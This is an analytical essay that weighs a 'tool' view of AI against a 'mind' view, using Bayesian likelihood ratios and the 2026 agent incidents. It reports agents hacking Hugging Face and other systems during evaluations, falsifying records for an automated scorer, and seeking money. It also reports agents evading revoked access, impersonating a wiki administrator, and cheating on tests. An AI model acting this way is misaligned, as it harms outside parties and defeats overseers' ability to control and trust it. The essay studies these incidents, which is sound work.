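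A commenter on that post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do so. Most of the details fit this explanation better than they fit a hidden purpose. The falsified records were meant for the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. The clearest signs were harmless-sounding labels that agents put on malicious material they sent to Hugging Face. Most of the tampering therefore does not count as concealment in this comparison, because the agents did not aim it at people.

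The agents' restraint is the hardest fact to explain under the mind view, because a group with an independent purpose and few scruples would have had little reason to show any. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, using an email account it had reached through a hacked system. It asked for consent on the message board. Another agent replied that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access) and vetoed it, and the first agent obeyed. A different agent refused to join the attack at all because it judged the activity malicious. When Hugging Face cut off access, one of the agents that noticed decided to wait, and another reported on the board that a password had stopped working.

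### The agents that gave up their own tasks

One part of the Hugging Face case does not fit neatly under overreach. Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, for instance because it might have to disable its own practice target with no way to restore it. Agents volunteered for these experiments, or gave in to pressure from others, so that the group could learn something. One agent that still had a very large allowance of working time worried about wasting it, then reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero and called the sacrifice rational.

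An agent that spoils its own task to help strangers cheat on theirs is working against what people asked it to do, and nobody told these agents to put the group first. This is the best candidate in the record for harm from a system's own goals, if the rule for such harm is read literally.

There are three reasons not to go that far. First, many of the volunteers believed they had already lost, because their transcripts showed they had seen the flag by a forbidden route, so they thought the score they were giving up was worthless. Second, OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents when they have a tool for it, and it thinks this habit carried over to the message board. Messages on the board were often written as orders, and METR says the agents may have taken them for instructions. Third, the group's whole purpose was to get passing scores on tasks that people had set, so one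 agent's sacrifice still helped others with their assignments.

The sacrifices also fit poorly with the classic prediction about self-preservation. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off, whereas these agents accepted what one of them called "permadeath". A defender of the mind view can reply that the robot would accept losing one copy of itself if the remaining copies won more games, and that nearly all these agents were copies of the same model. That is a good reply, but it depends on the group being a single agent with one aim, and METR saw considerable confusion and conflict on the agents' board as well as cooperation.

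The attack on Hugging Face is therefore overreach. The sacrifices within it should stay classified as unclear, because a habit learned in training and a new loyalty to other agents would have looked much the same over five days. Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving agents tasks they could still solve and testing whether they would give up their own success to help an agent they don't know. METR could not try this on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

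Anthropic's cases give no reason to classify them as anything more serious than overreach. Mythos 5 did the most alarming things of the four, including looking for money, but each step was part of its attempt to get the flag. None of the public accounts of the break-ins at OpenAI or Anthropic describes an agent that kept going for a purpose unrelated to its test. They describe agents that understood a limit and treated it as another obstacle. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents did so together.

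## Weighing the evidence for each view

Nobody has yet confirmed a case of harm from an AI system's own goals, which looks like evidence against the mind view, but a few cases remain unclear. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents spoiled their own tasks to help others, and another agent reportedly kept posting to Discord after its operator revoked its access. Hindustan Times describes two more cases. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noticed agents trying, without authorisation, to mine cryptocurrency and open connections through a firewall. If this didn't somehow serve their assigned tasks, it was something stranger than overreach. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so they hurt nobody. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour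 came from training models to resist prompt injections, the hidden commands that attackers plant in material an agent reads.

The harms are much more common if they include overreach, in which an AI causes harm nobody asked for while pursuing a goal it was given. Agents from several companies have broken into real systems, and one removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. There are few recorded cases of AI causing harm for a purpose nobody gave it.

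### What an empty record is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change someone's confidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives the mind view against the tool view before looking at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the mind view is true divided by its probability if the tool view is true. A ratio below 1 favours the tool view.

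Let *a* be the probability, on a given view, that at least one harm results from a system's own goals by the end of 2026. Let *d* be the probability that, if any such harm occurs, somebody detects at least one and records its cause correctly. If nobody files a false report, the record contains such a case with probability *a* × *d* and contains none with probability 1 − *a* × *d*.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, so **all the values of *a* and *d* below are invented**. The value of *a* for the tool view is 0.02 throughout.

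| *a* on the mind view | *d* | Empty record, mind view | Empty record, tool view | Likelihood ratio | Someone who gave the mind view 50% now gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 23% |

In the first row, the probability of a recorded case under the mind view is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, so the probability of an empty record is 0.65. Under the tool view, the probability of a recorded case is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, so the probability of an empty record is 0.99. Dividing 0.65 by 0.99 gives about 0.66.

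The result depends mostly on how likely harm by 2026 was under the mind view and how likely people were to notice it. Raising the tool view's *a* from 0.02 to 0.10 changes the first ratio only from 0.66 to 0.68. A person's final probability also depends heavily on their starting one. On the first row's numbers, someone who gave the mind view 90 per cent should drop to 86, and someone who gave it 10 per cent should drop to 7, so the two will still disagree strongly.

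One confirmed case would have a far larger effect than the empty record does. On the first row's numbers, its ratio would be 0.35 divided by 0.01, or 35, which would raise someone's confidence in the mind view from 50 per cent to 97. This ratio depends heavily on the tool view's *a*. Raising *a* to 0.10 would cut the ratio to 7, so a confirmed case would count less against someone who had said all along that such cases might occasionally turn up.

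For the same reason, the unclear candidates deserve more attention than their number suggests. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that one of them is genuine. They should average the two results, giving 40 per cent a weight of nine-tenths and 97 per cent a weight of one-tenth, which comes to about 46 per cent. If they put the chance at 18 per cent, the average is about 50 per cent, so the empty record leaves their starting estimate unchanged.

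The events of 2026 suggest that the true value of *d* is well below 1. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, a LessWrong post, calls it lucky that the Hugging Face incident came to light, partly because the victim went public and OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its part. Other OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated one of its administrators by replacing a letter in his username with a near-identical Cyrillic one. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. Someone also has to recognise the harm for what it is, which usually requires the transcripts.

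But *d* rises with the number of harms, because each one is another chance for somebody to notice. It rises much less if the harms all happen inside one company and fall into the same gap in its monitoring.

### Replies to the argument from scarcity

The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in a 2009 article in *Philosophical Studies*, with the fossil record as his main example. If finding a fossil midway between two species would support the idea that they share an ancestor, then searching and finding none must count against it, though perhaps only slightly, since most organisms leave no fossil. The same reasoning applies to AI incidents, and the first two rows of the table show how small the effect can be.

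Defenders of the mind view reply that the systems of 2020 to 2026 were too weak. This reply is fair, since Omohundro and Bostrom had both limited their predictions to powerful systems. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) suggests that takeover has remained unlikely even as systems became more able because it would require dependability. Today's agents can do remarkable things, but not dependably. In the terms used above, the defenders' reply lowers *a*. If *a* was only 0.05 and *d* was 0.5, the ratio is 0.98, and the empty record provides almost no evidence.

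Someone who replies that the agents of 2026 were too weak to have dangerous goals cannot also present those agents as proof that AI systems now have such goals. The reply also applies only while agents remain weak, and Skorburg expects the gap between capability and reliability to close eventually. Anyone who relies on it should therefore say now what a system would have to do to count as strong. Agents that found unknown flaws and took administrator control of a company's internal service are already much more capable than the chatbots of 2023.

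Another reply is that capable systems would hide. Scott Alexander writes in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a real superintelligence would try to prevent any useful warning shots. Hiding lowers *d* but does not change *a*. If *d* fell to 0.05 on the mind view and stayed at 0.5 on the tool view, an *a* of 0.7 would give a ratio of 0.97.

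Critics can answer that the mind view gains almost no support from an empty record, even if it predicts one. The probability of an empty record is at most 1 on the mind view and 0.99 on the tool view, so the ratio can't exceed about 1.01. Someone who already believed in hidden systems may go on believing in them, but the empty record gives them almost no new reason to.

The claim that systems were too weak to act on goals of their own also conflicts with the claim that they were skilful enough to conceal those goals, unless the two claims are about different systems. The agents that investigators caught in 2026 hid their actions badly. This might mean that no agents can hide well, or only that investigators don't catch the ones that do.

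### Which view expected overreach

There is plenty of evidence to weigh on overreach, and proponents of the tool view recognized this risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expected machines to take orders too literally, accepted that some models deceive, and warned about training towards a single objective. But their 2025 essay says that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". The worst break-ins of 2026 were carried out during development by models that no customer had asked to hack anything, including one that was never meant for release.

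*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, acknowledges three mistakes in its earlier work. That work paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. It also underplayed how unevenly AI improves, and so underestimated how fast AI could advance in fields such as hacking.

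Some of their opponents had been closer to right. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had disputed their claim that people could manage the risks by controlling AI from outside, without also getting its aims right. Yudkowsky and Soares had written in August 2025 that weaker systems would sometimes try to escape, mostly in contrived laboratory scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels and lists getting round a shutdown to carry on with a task as a troubling behaviour. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point the same way. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2.

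Bostrom's version of the mind view did worse, because these agents behaved badly while they were still easy to stop.

Suppose that in mid-2025 a holder of the tool view gave a 30 per cent chance of serious, knowing overreach against outsiders by the end of 2026, someone who expected early signs gave 60 per cent, and a follower of Bostrom gave 15 per cent. These numbers are also invented. The next table combines them with the absence of any such incident from the record, for a reader who starts at even odds between the tool view and one version of the mind view.

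| Version of the mind view | Ratio for overreach | Ratio for the empty record | Combined | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early signs, own-goal harm unlikely so soon (*a* = 0.2) | 2 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 65% |
| Early signs, own-goal harm likely (*a* = 0.7) | 2 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 57% |
| Good behaviour until the turn (*a* = 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 33% |

Multiplying the ratios probably overstates the support for the two versions that expect early signs. On those versions, a year full of overreach should also make harm from a system's own goals more likely, so its absence is more surprising. The first row is also sensitive to the guess about the tool view. If someone who holds that view would have given overreach a 50 per cent chance instead of 30, the combined ratio falls to 1.09 and the reader's final probability to 52 per cent.

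A ratio of 2 may also be too high because the mistakes Narayanan and Kapoor admit concern how careful companies are and how quickly AI learns to hack, not whose goals the agents served. A person could accept both corrections and still hold that AI is a tool, but one that companies handle less carefully than they had thought.

Longer Ramblings' *We have been warned* offers two explanations, an incompetent company or a fundamentally hard problem, and says it is difficult to tell which is right without knowing what safeguards OpenAI had in place. The August technical reports have since described many of those safeguards, and they give some support to each explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's repair in July held for less than two days.

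The two views also differ on obedience. Alexander points out that the agents plainly broke the test's rules but also did what their training had rewarded, which he calls "the whole problem". On the tool view, this means the agents were badly made and their makers should improve them. MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, answers in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* that developers can only patch such faults by trial and error, without knowing what caused them. One of its examples is xAI's failure to get the Grok chatbot to behave as the company wanted. This is good evidence of weak control, but it doesn't show that Grok had aims, since things without aims, such as the weather, can also be hard to control. A better test is whether improved training makes overreach rarer in each new generation of models or only moves it elsewhere.

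### What each side said after July 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor see the incidents mainly as a security problem. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they would spend additional money on controlling agents rather than aligning them. They no longer suggest that control is easy. They write that agent security is still unsolved and will keep pace with capability only if companies invest in it.

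Narayanan and Kapoor also say events bore out their argument that dangerous behaviour would emerge gradually enough for people to see it and respond. In their view, the agents' conduct became public while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and were poor at hiding what they did. This is a reasonable reading, but it does little to distinguish the two views, since Yudkowsky and Soares also expected clumsy early signs. How people respond next will be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor call it an open question whether public anger will change how companies behave, and they accept the answer as a test of their framework. If similar break-ins continue after a year of angry headlines and new controls, that should count against it.

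Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe the same events as agents breaking loose. They stress that groups of agents gathered resources, pressured one another, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. Yet they too say that the agents were coordinating to cheat on tasks. Their definition of wanting does not depend on who set the target, so they can accept the label "overreach" and be just as alarmed.

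Alexander, who shares much of their worry, said he found it hard to understand anyone who changed their mind over the incident. He thought it should have been the most ordinary thing to expect. That reaction makes sense for someone already nearly convinced. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves a person at 95 per cent to only 97, but a person at 50 per cent to 67. People who changed their minds were not being foolish unless they had already heard and accepted everything that convinced him.

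He was also impatient with people who found the mildness of the attack reassuring. A patient whose first symptom of cancer is a slight cough, he wrote, should not conclude that the cancer is slight. This comparison assumes a known diagnosis, but the two sides here still disagree about the underlying cause. Both expected the first incidents to be mild, so the mildness does little to favor either view.

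Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, called the break-ins "significant loss of control events" at a Hindustan Times summit in November. He asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. His explanation of the attack, however, describes overreach. He said that OpenAI had asked its agents to do well on a cyber exam and that they had decided to steal information to do so. OpenAI's technical report also describes the actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test. Though they differ sharply in tone, Russell and OpenAI both trace the agents' goal to the test they were given.

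Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, drew the distinction most clearly in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He took a little comfort from the system not having built a goal for itself and only trying to cheat on a test. He still wanted AI development to slow down or pause, because he expected more such incidents and saw no guarantee of preventing them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

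Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, is more dismissive and argues that the agents were neither cheating nor hacking. He says that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. This explains how the agents reached the server, but not why they continued after noting that the attack was out of scope.

Two people who were already worried about AI became more so. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she began METR's investigation with a basically wrong idea of what had happened. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately, or one agent that had spawned several helpers, but the attack involved large teams of agents that were meant to be isolated. Her surprise suggests that even people who expected early signs did not expect this one, which is a reason not to raise the 60 per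 cent above with hindsight. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that his worry about people losing a conflict with machines had just gone up. The agents' communication and selflessness frightened him most. Selflessness is also the hardest part of the case to classify, so much of his alarm rests on the least settled evidence.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned others on his side against concluding, as many people had, that the attack showed alignment training to be a failure. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied any to some of the models involved. Alexander, who quotes him, notes that this was only a guess. If it is right, the attack is weaker evidence about what carefully trained systems will do, though Shlegeris did not claim that such training would have prevented it.

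### Views that mix the two

Many people think that AI is a tool up to some level of autonomy and something else beyond it. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, distinguishes controllable "tool" AI that helps with work such as research from autonomous systems that nobody can control, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026). This view fits the incident record well, because deepfake generators and chatbots behave like tools and nearly all the overreach comes from agents that carry out many steps on their own.

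The mixed view may fit the incidents only because it is too flexible. Deepfake generators have no permissions to exceed, so the difference between their incidents and those involving agents could reflect opportunity alone. To do better than the tool view, a mixed view would have to predict that agents given more time and independence depart from their tasks more often, even when their access and safeguards are the same. Its holders would also have to state in advance which systems they expect to behave like tools and which like minds. If they decide this after each incident, no incident can count against their view.

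Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* offers another mixed view. It compares people who give tasks to agents with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for because he could not list in advance all the limits on his wish. On this account, the danger comes from the wording of the request, and an agent can cause harm without any purpose of its own. The comparison fits the gym booking very well but fits the Hugging Face incident badly, because the testers did state the limit and the agents understood it.

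Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, prefer the word "feral", for something that was once tame, slipped out of control and became worse than wild. Their examples are goats that settlers brought to islands, which then destroyed the vegetation, and the printing press, which for a time produced upheavals that its early users could neither foresee nor contain. A press has no mind, so a technology can escape its makers' purposes without having purposes of its own. But the press escaped through people who did have their own purposes, such as Martin Luther. No such person directed OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face's servers, and the two views disagree about how to explain that.

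Nearly all these descriptions of the 2026 incidents were written after the event, so they don't count as predictions. They can still help people agree on what to do. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology guide had a section on why it was hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario. A year later they proposed a middle ground between AI safety researchers and security engineers, and it consisted almost entirely of practical measures. People who disagree about what AI is can apparently still agree on measures such as reading its logs.

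Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* likewise concludes that several rival accounts are partly true. It tries to avoid talk of what the agents wanted and to consider only what they did. This approach is useful for classifying incidents, and it still allows us to ask whether an agent stopped when its task ended.

### Counting causes instead of incidents

The likelihood ratios above apply to independent pieces of evidence, and most AI incidents are not independent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they shared a model, a test and a message board, and each had read what the others were doing. Treating each agent as separate evidence with a ratio of only 1.1 would multiply the odds in favour of the mind view by a 29-digit number, which is far more confidence than one week of events at one company can justify.

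The count also depends on whether one counts actions, runs, models or sets of tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Counting the two models, or the one set of tests, gives a number closer to the amount of independent evidence than counting actions or runs.

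Separate episodes can share a cause too. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, divides the events at OpenAI into three episodes, which he calls "civilizations". He traces their beginning to one training effort in May, when the company was teaching a model to work with other agents and to be highly persistent, sometimes on tasks that were accidentally impossible. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to the language, as did the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. The word suggests minds, and it also makes the episodes easy to count as three independent events. Some of the later agents got in with keys that earlier ones had left behind, so the episodes were one chain.

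Similar behaviour in models from different companies is stronger evidence, but not as strong as it seems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, cites figures from the UK institute showing that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on 7.8 per cent of its tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6 per cent. The models come from two developers, which rules out a quirk of one laboratory. But both developers reward their models for completing tasks, which could explain why both models cheat. Two pieces of evidence that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 multiply the odds by 4 if they are independent, but by only 2 if the second was bound to follow from the first. The results for these two models probably fall somewhere between those cases.

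Publicity also leads people to count the same evidence twice. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new and asks why it affected people so strongly. Anyone who had already considered years of AI systems cheating in tests should change their view only in response to what the attack added, mainly its scale and the cooperation between agents.

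The opposite mistake is to let thousands of ordinary cases outweigh a single informative one. A deepfake scam has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since both views predicted such scams, but a small error in that ratio compounds over many cases. If someone gives each scam a ratio of 0.999 because misuse seems to fit the tool view slightly better, 10,000 scams cut the odds of the mind view by a factor of about 22,000. Even a confirmed case of harm from a system's own goals, with the ratio of 35 worked out earlier, would leave the odds more than 600 times lower than where they began.

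The scams are better treated as one observation, that misuse dominated the record up to 2026, and both views made this very likely. A well-documented case from another developer, in which the model was trained differently and its task had already ended, would be more informative than all of the scams or another thousand transcripts from OpenAI's test in July. ROME might be such a case if investigators could establish what use its agents had for the cryptocurrency.
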